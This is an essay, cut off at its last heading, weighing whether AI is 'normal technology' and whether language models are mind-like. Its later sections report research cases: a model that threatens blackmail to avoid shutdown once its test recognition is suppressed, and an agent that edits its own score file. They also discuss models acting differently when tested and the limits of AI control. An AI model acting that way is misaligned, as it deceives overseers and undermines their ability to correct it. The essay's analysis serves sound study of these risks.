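Before developers can build a tool that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, researchers need a method that finds the warning signs in patients' records. Methods can improve slowly even when many people work on them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI researchers sidelined neural networks for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans's analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

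A company then has to turn the method into a product that works in practice. Epic, which sells software for patient records, built a sepsis tool that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example, and the best-known reply to them, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also discusses it. Test scores can overstate how well a model would do at real work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

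At the early adoption stage, some hospitals try the product. According to the AI Futures Project, the medical director spends long hours in meetings, the hospital pays millions, specialists connect the tool to its systems, and doctors go to training sessions. Doctors also need time to learn which alerts deserve attention.

Finally, institutions adapt. A hospital might let nurses start treatment after an alert, for example, and lawmakers might have to decide who is liable when a doctor ignores one. Regulation can delay the earlier stages too. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, which required owners to reorganise production.

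The stages also feed back into one another, so slow adoption can delay improvements to the technology itself. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, with better cars collecting better data, but this took over two decades because companies could not safely put large numbers of unproven cars on the road.

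Alexander and his colleagues answer that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades reflect how much data AI needed rather than a fixed limit. They are right that future systems may learn from less data. But proving that a car is safe is a separate problem from teaching it to drive. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without one for the company to be 95 percent confident that they do no worse, however quickly they learned to drive. A society can decide to demand less proof, as it does with teenagers, but that requires changing its institutions rather than improving the AI.

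### Intelligence, power and self-improvement

People who expect an explosion usually reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around such delays. Like Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence is a single scale. They argue that what matters for society is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so improvements in AI will often make people more powerful too. They therefore think the fair comparison is between an AI system alone and people using AI.

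The critics find this evasive. The AI Futures Project points to the satirical 2017 paper *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a long thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that if every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in "humans with AI", humans stay ahead by definition.

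Chess tests the second objection. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted matches in which a person and a computer played as a team, and for years he argued that such teams could beat the best computer alone. According to the essay, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan answers that most tasks are not like chess, where the human limit is how much a brain can compute. Writing has limits of its own, and medical research is limited by knowledge that nobody has yet collected. The critics' best counterexample is the prediction of protein structures, where accuracy had stalled at around 40 percent before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. So human performance was far from the limit in at least one important scientific task.

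Despite these objections, intelligence is still distinct from power, because a brilliant system can do little without money, equipment or permission to act. But people may give it these things precisely because it is capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same distinction to recursive self-improvement. The AI as Normal Technology guide argues that it will not lead to superintelligence, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system and better technical design does not remove them. Much of the most valuable knowledge about medicine and society comes from experiments on people, and they think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. For similar reasons, they argue in a separate essay that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not be a milestone like the first atomic bomb. The bomb had immediate effects and everyone could see that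 it had worked, but they expect neither to be true of AGI.

The AI Futures Project replies that AI companies themselves face few of these delays. They are lightly regulated, they know how to use AI, and they can put a new model to work on the day they finish it. METR's findings at Anthropic support this part of the reply. The disputed part is the suggestion that a superintelligence could then clear the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That would require AI to be far better than people at influencing others, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. The dispute therefore depends partly on their prediction about persuasion.

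### Control without solved alignment

Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want from it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to regard alignment as an unsolved problem on which everything else depends. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that people can control AI without solving alignment, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

"AI as Normal Technology" proposes controlling AI with methods that engineers already use. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can track the system in use and alert a person when something unusual happens. The principle of least privilege gives each program only the access that its job requires. The paper's example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A request to write an email often doesn't show whether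 the user is a marketer or a thief, and giving the model enough personal information to tell them apart would create new risks. Spam filters and browser warnings work better because they act at the point where the message does harm.

Alexander and his colleagues accept that control is useful while AI is close to human level. In one version of their scenario, even a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But they doubt that control would hold against a much more capable adversary. They compare the problem to espionage, where an intelligence agency locks its doors but also needs to know that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. The phishing example doesn't address this point, because the adversary in it is a human criminal using AI as a tool.

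The two sides recommend much the same precautions for moderately capable systems, but they disagree about how many years those precautions will be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth selling. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that companies in a race may accept errors to move faster. A system that is dependable in ordinary work can also still cause a single disaster.

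Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about safety and economics rest on different grounds. They made this point in May 2026 in reply to Thompson, who accepted the case for slow economic effects but not the case for calm about AI's dangers. Slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because attackers don't have to reorganise before they benefit from AI, as companies do. The danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability and on how well society has prepared.

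### How widely people use AI, and how much

The evidence for or against the thesis is how quickly AI spreads and what happens to output when it does. A model's test scores don't count either way, as the authors pointed out when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025.

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor judged the spread of AI by the most cautious institutions when they should have looked at the most eager individuals. Hospitals still lack a good sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Alexander, a doctor himself, describes colleagues who type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Workers can consult a chatbot much as a lawyer would consult a paralegal, without a committee, budget or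 training programme, so they skip much of the process that slowed the sepsis tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor look at how much people use AI. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text and images. But it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, and the estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of working hours gives the assumed gain during the hours in which people use AI, about 25 percent. If that gain stayed the same and AI use reached 40 percent of working hours, productivity would rise by about 10 percent, a large but one-time increase.

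Hours of use are a poor measure of some effects, however. The AI Futures Project mentions the suspicion that White House staff used a chatbot to work out tariff rates in 2025. The government denies it, and the evidence is circumstantial, but a single short session could in principle affect world trade. Science provides firmer evidence that adoption can be fast. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that the number of papers using AI quadrupled across 20 fields between 2012 and 2022. They explain that companies lose customers when a careless use of AI fails, whereas scientists can publish first and leave others to find the errors. On this account, diffusion is slow where adopters suffer the consequences of AI's mistakes.

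The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. That is faster than "decades" suggests, but a firm counts as a user long before it has reorganised its work.

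Companies' use of AI has grown more than its reported effect on their profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this at the early adoption stage. It could also happen if competition forced companies to pass their savings on to customers, so the flat share alone does not prove that AI is adding little.

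### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the hardest case for the thesis, because programmers adopted AI early and AI is good at writing code. In research described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

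A simple calculation shows how both of the first two figures can be true. Suppose coding makes up a share $f$ of the work behind a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Releases then become 1.3 times as frequent if

$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{2.8} = \frac{1}{1.3}$$

which gives $f \approx 0.36$. The results would therefore make sense if coding had been a little over a third of the work, with design, testing and decisions about what to build making up the rest. The calculation takes the highest figure for activity and treats more activity as faster work, so it illustrates the bottleneck and does not measure it.

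The weak response in downloads suggests a further limit, which is the time users have for new software. These findings are good evidence of a gap between methods and products, but they would not include some benefits, such as those from a program that a company writes for its own use and never releases.

Claims about what agents can build also need checking at the product stage. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the full record of the run. But they accepted that the experiment adds to growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This is consistent with their thesis as long as useful products and organisational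 changes take much longer to follow.

Radiology shows why automating a task may not remove the job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Another explanation is that hospitals order more scans when each one is quicker to read, in which case employment depends on how much demand rises when the price falls.

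### Quiggin's knife-edge

The economist John Quiggin asked the same question about computing as a whole in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber (John Q, 2005). He imagined computer power doubling every two years for twenty years, making computers a thousand times more powerful. If people used them for much the same things as before, computing would become almost free and the rest of the economy would carry on as usual. If digital methods took over more and more kinds of production, those industries would begin to improve as fast as computing. This had already happened in communications, where technical progress had run at 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, then jumped around 1990 to 70 percent for whatever could be digitized.

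Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, $e$, which says how strongly buyers respond to price. If $e$ is constant, the quantity that people buy at price $p$ is $Q = kp^{-e}$, where $k$ is a constant. Spending is price times quantity:

$$pQ = kp^{1-e}$$

Halving the price therefore multiplies spending by $2^{e-1}$. Ten halvings bring the price down to about a thousandth of what it was.

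| Elasticity $e$ | Spending after one halving | Spending after ten halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.87 times as much | a quarter as much |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 1.15 times as much | 4 times as much |

Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because computing's share of the economy stays roughly steady only if $e$ is very close to one. In 2005 he judged $e$ to be a little above one. He suggested it might stay close to one because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, in which each steady improvement requires many times more computation.

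Quiggin (2026) republished his argument in November and applied it to AI. Companies sell the output of language models by the token, a small piece of text, and tokens are becoming much cheaper. He writes that if superintelligent agents arrive, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and change others little. In that case, investors will lose most of what they have put into giant data centers. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" at the time, but said nobody can tell for sure.

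An economy can stay near the knife-edge for a generation, although faster price cuts would shorten that time. If $e = 1.2$ and the price of computing halves every two years, spending on computing takes twenty years to quadruple. An economy growing at 3 percent a year becomes 1.8 times as large in that time, so computing's share would only slightly more than double.

Elasticity can also change as the product does. Halving the price of an unreliable bookkeeping agent may attract few new customers, whereas making it reliable could attract many at the old price. Use can also grow while the share of spending shrinks. With $e = 0.8$, people still buy 1.74 times as much computation each time the price halves. An economy could therefore use very large numbers of moderately capable AI systems while spending less and less on them, and investors could lose their money while AI became far more common.

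### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They expected this to hold particularly for teams, especially those with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Their reason is that both tasks have a high irreducible error, a part of the result that depends on chance, and that trained people are already close to that limit. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If an event's chance is $p$ and a forecaster says $f$, the expected score is

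$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

and lower is better. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A forecaster who says exactly 70 percent expects a score of 0.21, and one who says 80 percent expects 0.22. Even a perfect forecaster can improve on the second person by only 0.01, because the first term does not depend on skill.

However, the limit depends on what forecasters can learn from the evidence. Suppose someone finds a way to divide such elections into two equal groups, with the candidate's chance of winning at 95 percent in one and 45 percent in the other. The average is still 70 percent, but the best expected score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. The AI Futures Project argues that apparent limits keep falling in this way. In 1980 professional pundits might have seemed to be at the limit, but researchers later identified "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records,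 and then found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why progress should stop at the level of the best human forecasters of 2025.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the limit moves as data and training improve. They deny that much more computation gives AI the kind of decisive advantage it does in chess, because a trained team with simple tools can extract almost everything useful from the evidence. The main question is therefore whether AI can find patterns that such a team would miss.

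Recent tests do not yet contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20 percent behind superforecasters. If the trend continues in a straight line, the models will match superforecasters by the middle of 2027. The essay takes this as a sign that the prediction is failing, but members of the public are not trained forecasters, and matching superforecasters would not mean meaningfully outperforming them. Results after parity will be more informative, because Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation implies that AI's scores should level off near those of superforecasters rather than keep improving at the same rate.

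The essay's prediction about persuasion has held up less well. The essay cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates, but that result concerns arguments, not actions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) is a closer test of the prediction. Its AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

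Debate champions and canvassers are trained people, a factor of nearly three is a meaningful margin, and a donation is an action. But it is doubtful that donating goes against the donor's self-interest. Donors end up with less money, but many are glad to have given it, and a charity's request is very different from a fraud. The experiment therefore does not strictly refute the prediction, which also put most weight on people who work in teams with tools. It still counts heavily against the reason behind the prediction, because professional canvassers were evidently far from the limit of what persuasion can achieve. Researchers could hardly run the strict test, because they would have to try to talk people into harming themselves.

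If AI is much better than professionals at persuading people, some of the outside bottlenecks become less reliable, since many of them depend on people's approval. But persuading a stranger to donate once is much easier than persuading a regulator to waive a safety trial. The regulator has colleagues, rules and time to think, and other people may be using equally persuasive systems to argue the opposite.

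### The horizon in the normal view

Although Narayanan and Kapoor reject the singularity, they also decline to make predictions beyond a certain point. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, in which controlling AI makes up a growing part of most people's work. They write only "We do not know" about what comes after that. They compare themselves with people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

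They think social effects can be predicted much less far ahead. They wrote in 2025 that AI's effects on society in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if its abilities stop improving. They attribute this uncertainty to the many ways ordinary people respond to a technology and to one another, whereas Vinge thought minds greater than ours would make the future unpredictable. They expect to be able to predict further ahead once the world they describe has arrived.

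Alexander and his colleagues complain that Narayanan and Kapoor will not say when the unknown period will begin. From the comparison with industry and electricity, they guess that it might be 50 to 100 years away. Even then, they argue, some preparation now would be sensible, since people wish earlier generations had acted sooner on climate change and antibiotic resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that asking for a detailed scenario of 2035 or 2045 makes sense only within their critics' worldview. They also say that Alexander and his colleagues mostly fail to address their argument, because they themselves do not consider self-improvement the central question, as their critics do.

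Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently predict the speed of a change without predicting its content, but their evidence for slowness comes mainly from firms, hospitals and other institutions. AI companions, which few people foresaw, spread without such institutions having to adopt them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labor market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that gradual effects do not make a technology normal, because a transformation can take decades and still be unlike any before it.

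## Whether AI systems are mind-like, and what follows if they are

To call an AI system mind-like is to claim that describing its goals and beliefs helps predict its behaviour. People who work with AI agents routinely describe them this way, saying that an agent is trying to pass a test or thinks a file is missing. Nobody predicts what an electric motor will do by describing what it wants. If the claim is true, AI differs from electricity in a way that affects how people should test and control it, however slowly it changes the economy.

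### Consciousness, goals and prediction

People who argue about whether AI has a mind may be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers: whether it is conscious, whether it really has goals, or whether treating it as a mind predicts its behaviour better than treating it as a program.

Philosophers distinguish subjective experience (phenomenal consciousness) from access consciousness, which a thought has when it is available for reasoning, speech and action. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, note wide agreement that AI could in principle have access consciousness, but phenomenal consciousness in AI is much more controversial. Asking a system whether it has experiences does not help much, because models trained on vast amounts of text can give convincing introspective answers that come from what they have memorised rather than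 from self-knowledge (Ackerman, 2026, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*). Whether AI systems have experiences matters a great deal for how people ought to treat them. But knowing the answer would not show what an agent will do with a company's passwords, which is what the company needs to know when deciding whether to share them.

Whether AI systems really have goals and beliefs is also hard to settle. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews Grindrod's argument that the words language models produce refer to things. Grindrod applies the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory that words refer if whatever produces them relies on a mapping to the outside world, and thinks language models do this. The review objects that a system could rely on such a mapping without intending anything, and finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency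 people ascribe to them. Like Searle's view, this conclusion is about what a system is, so an engineer could accept it and still find that the best way to predict an agent is to ask what it is trying to do.

Settling the dispute over whether AI is ordinary technology depends mainly on prediction, because both sides make claims about what AI systems will do and whether people can control them.

### The intentional stance

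The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict how something will behave. An observer taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to its parts. One taking the design stance assumes that it will work as designed. One taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. To predict a chess computer's next move, someone could trace the currents in its circuits, read its program, or assume that it wants to win and will therefore take an undefended queen. The last method takes about a second and usually predicts the move correctly.

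The stance also works on things that nobody would call minds. We can say that a thermostat turns on the heating because it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 18. But the rule "it turns on the heating below 20 degrees" predicts just as much. It is therefore more useful to call a system mind-like only to the extent that ascribing goals and beliefs to it predicts more than the best alternative does.

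We can often predict what a language model will do without taking the intentional stance, by looking at how frequently it did the same thing in similar cases. This works well while new cases resemble old ones. The intentional stance is worth using if it also makes correct predictions in new situations, such as when somebody blocks an agent's usual way of doing a job.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan explains in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) why talking about machines as if they had minds is usually harmless. People say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, but they don't treat machines as minds to the point of telling a mail server to try harder. People do tell language models to try harder, and this can change the result, so the talk is no longer as clearly harmless. Shanahan did not rule out that a system built on a language model could deserve to be described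 as having beliefs.

The stance is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says it is often helpful in practice, but warns that a model's "beliefs" change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A colleague who believes on Monday that the office closes at five will probably still believe it on Tuesday, but two copies of one model may act on opposite beliefs because they have received different text. Anyone who uses the stance therefore has to ascribe beliefs to a copy in a particular context rather than to the model in general.

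### The objections of Dennett and Kelly

Dennett rejected the singularity. In *The Singularity*, a short essay on the website Edge, he compared it to an urban legend, with some scientific plausibility and a thrilling punch line about robot rulers. He thought the public would always imagine a human-like agent inside a box that did impressive things, when the box really contained "a mindless slave, the latest advance in auto-pilots", which was powerful because it lacked human worries, memories and allegiances. He worried that people would give such machines authority far beyond their competence. Each step would make sense on its own, as when a doctor defers to a diagnostic system that is more reliable than any colleague, but people would gradually lose the skill to manage without the machines.

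This is consistent with Dennett's own intentional stance, which people can use to predict a chess computer's moves without implying that the computer understands anything else. His description of machines as "basically clueless in almost all regards" no longer fits well, given what AI can now do in mathematics and programming. His warning about misplaced trust holds up better, since agents still fail at long tasks and people still have to check their work. He also left little room for anything between a humanlike agent and a mindless tool, yet a system could lack every human emotion and still pursue a target by methods that nobody had planned.

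The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of a mind that is simply greater than a human one because, like Hanson, he denies that intelligence is a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel. No measurement ranks them all on one scale, and a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly also argues from engineering that no design can be the best at everything, so specialised minds will outperform one built to do every job.

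Kelly is right that "smarter than humans" is vague, but comparing AI with people doesn't require a single scale. If a system does better than people at every ability on a list, it is better overall at those abilities, however they are weighted. His argument does show why this condition is hard to meet. If a system had a 90 percent chance of beating people at each of twenty abilities, and these chances were independent, it would have only a $0.9^{20}$, or 12 percent, chance of beating them at all twenty. The real chance could be much higher, because abilities that come from the same training are unlikely to be independent. The choice of abilities also matters, since an AI could replace a programmer even if it were worse than a squirrel at finding acorns.

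Kelly also does not deny that machines can have minds. He calls AI "artificial aliens" and lists types of mind that people might build or meet, including one that can copy itself exactly many times and one made of millions of dumb minds working together. His objection therefore counts against superintelligence and humanlike pictures of AI, but it is compatible with the existence of many mind-like systems that are good at some things and bad at others.

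Narayanan and Kapoor think a humanlike picture of AI is a poor guide to its social effects. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they also treat superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Their point about social effects is persuasive in their own example of the sepsis tool. Imagining the tool as a clever doctor would not have helped anyone foresee the false alerts, the training sessions or the questions of liability. But an individual user who wants a chatbot to find the weak point in a contract may well get a better answer by briefing it as they would a colleague, even if thinking of AI that way would mislead a labour economist.

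People's strong impression that they are talking to someone is not good evidence that AI systems are mind-like. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that humans instinctively attribute mental states to anything that can converse, probably because the abilities to converse and to infer mental states evolved together. It considers this instinct mistaken and dangerous when applied to language models, but also partly responsible for their popularity. This is a reason to judge the intentional stance by how well it predicts a system's behavior rather than by how natural it feels.

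### Why engineers cannot just read the program

The main argument for using the intentional stance is that the design stance, which works for ordinary software, often fails for language models. Programmers write the code that trains and runs a model, but they can learn very little from this code about how the model will answer a question. The answer depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. An engineer can inspect every one and still not know whether an agent will delete a file.

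Ethan Zuckerman makes this objection to the word "normal" in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025). When a conventional program he had written misbehaved, he could study its logic until he found his mistake. Companies correct many of a chatbot's known faults with a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that is added to whatever the user types. One version of Claude's system prompt contained hundreds of rules, including one against ever quoting song lyrics. A manager might correct an employee in much the same way, but a model may follow an instruction as no sensible employee would. Zuckerman's example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for about a day in 2025 brought up a conspiracy theory in reply to questions about the weather.

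Software can be unpredictable without being mind-like. The weather is hard to predict too, and it doesn't help to attribute desires to a storm. The case for describing AI systems in terms of beliefs and goals needs evidence that something in them works at least roughly as beliefs and goals do.

### Reading and changing a model's internal states

Researchers at Anthropic led by Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey provided some of this evidence in July 2026. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. The theory holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that many other processes can read. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

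A language model processes text in a series of layers. At layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, $h_{\ell,t}$. The researchers measured how a small change in this list would affect the final layer at the same position and at later ones, $t'$, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

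To list the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, the researchers multiply the state by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns numbers into words. Because $J_\ell$ is averaged over many texts, the list reflects what the model is generally disposed to say, without effects peculiar to one text. The researchers call these patterns the J-space.

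The researchers then changed the patterns to see whether the model's answers would change. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", the model answered 6. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a similar experiment in which replacing the "France" pattern with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. So one internal state contributed to several kinds of reasoning, as a belief does in a person.

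Another experiment shows a limit of the comparison with belief. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Someone who ascribed to it the belief that the text was French would have predicted the first two results correctly but not the third. Deleting the most active J-space patterns almost eliminated multi-step reasoning, but the model could still speak fluently and answer multiple-choice questions. Ascribing beliefs may therefore predict the model's behavior better on tasks that need several steps of reasoning than on routine ones.

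Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They note that people show similar splits, as when a visual illusion fools someone's judgement but not their hand movements. They also list large differences. Claude has no body, conversations leave no lasting trace in its connections, and it largely lacks the loops of activity that sustain the brain's workspace. Butlin and colleagues accept that some of the model's internal states are specially available for reasoning and report, but they want more evidence that these states form one connected system rather than a collection of separate mechanisms that share a property. They remain very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness.

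Anthropic was studying its own model, so independent checks are important. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of language models, reproduced some of the results on an openly available model. In a commentary published with the paper, he finds the evidence for a kind of working memory strong but calls the method a crude approximation that will miss some concepts and falsely detect others.

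### Models that can tell when they are being tested

A system that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it would be a good candidate for the intentional stance. Ordinary software can do this too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, but engineers had written it to do so, whereas a language model can do this without anyone writing such a rule.

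*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can recognise tests. The researchers showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked yes-or-no questions about which kind each was. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big companies did better than its predecessors. The scores are partly misleading because the models were also reacting to which AI had written the record. The study did not measure how often models try to recognise tests without being asked. However, Li and colleagues report that the research group Apollo found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of runs of its tests for scheming.

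Anthropic's researchers tested whether this recognition affects behaviour. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never threatened blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed patterns like these, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Nanda thinks there is probably a real effect but calls the experiment confounded, because suppressing a pattern also makes the model less likely to write certain words, which could itself change what it does next.

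*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports findings that count against a simple mind-like reading. The researchers studied six smaller, openly available models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator, to calculate a direction in the model's internal states that separates the two. In every model, this direction distinguished real conversations from test questions better than chance, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. The researchers then gave each model 1,000 questions from an honesty test, three times each, and another AI judged that at least 93.9 percent of the answers showed no awareness of being tested.

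A model might notice a test without mentioning it, so the low rate alone proves little. The internal signal also hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, which is a bigger problem for a mind-like reading. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six the strongest correlation was lower than a random direction gave. In a person, the belief "this is a test" would normally connect what they notice with what they say. In these models, the internal signal and what they said seem not to have been reliably connected, although pushing their internal states along the signal's direction did make them mention tests more often. The signal may also have tracked the style of exam questions rather than a belief about who is asking.

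Language models also do not always use their full abilities to pursue a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. For example, an agent that is not fully goal-directed might check ten figures accurately when that is its whole task, but check only three when it is writing a report that depends on all ten. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that combine several abilities, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Anyone who expected those models to do everything they could to reach a goal would have overestimated them. The models are from early 2025, and later ones may differ.

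### An agent that edits its own score

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 produced a case that can be explained both ways. The model's task was to improve a system's performance score, but it left the system alone and edited the file that contained the score.

An engineer could call this a software fault. The agent had permission to change a file that should have been read-only, and the instruction mentioned the score without ruling out this way of raising it. The engineer could also say that the agent was pursuing a high score, perhaps because training had rewarded high scores however it got them. The explanations differ in what they predict:

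| | Software fault | Goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers lock the file | The agent does the real work or stops | The agent looks for another shortcut, such as changing the program that calculates the score |
| The real work becomes harder | Little change | More cheating |
| The agent learns that someone will check | Little change | Less cheating, or cheating that is harder to spot |
| Remedy | Lock the file and clarify the instruction | Also change what training rewards, and calculate the score where the agent cannot reach it |

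Locking the file is the most informative experiment. Suppose the fault explanation gives a 2 percent chance that the agent will try a different shortcut in any one run, and the goal explanation gives 30 percent. If the agent does so in three runs out of ten, the result is

$$\frac{0.3^3 \times 0.7^7}{0.02^3 \times 0.98^7} \approx 320$$

times as likely if the goal explanation is true. If it never does so in ten runs, the fault explanation is favoured by about 29 to 1. The percentages are invented, but they show that a cheap experiment can separate the explanations without anyone deciding whether the agent "really" wants anything.

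Anthropic has some evidence of goal pursuit from the model's internals. As the model typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in its J-space, and at the sentence where it decided to make the edit, "realistic" appeared. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the data look plausible. That is possible, but "manipulation" also accurately describes what was happening, and a model could represent manipulation without aiming at it. Nanda considers the method useful for suggesting why a model did something, but less useful for confirming the explanation. He wants investigators to ask each time whether a suspicious action had a harmless cause.

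One such cause would be that the model treated the task as a test. Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 12 models in the test-recognition study, and Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. If so, the agent would cheat less if the file looked like a real company's records. The audit would then have overstated the danger in normal use, and the remedy would be more realistic tests.

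The behavior can also come from both a fault and a goal. If developers reward scores that an agent has faked, they have made an ordinary engineering mistake, and the result may be an agent that pursues scores. Locking the file is still worth doing first because it takes little effort and helps under either explanation. It is not enough if the agent then finds another way to fake its score, and a more capable agent will find more ways to do so.

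### What mind-like behaviour changes

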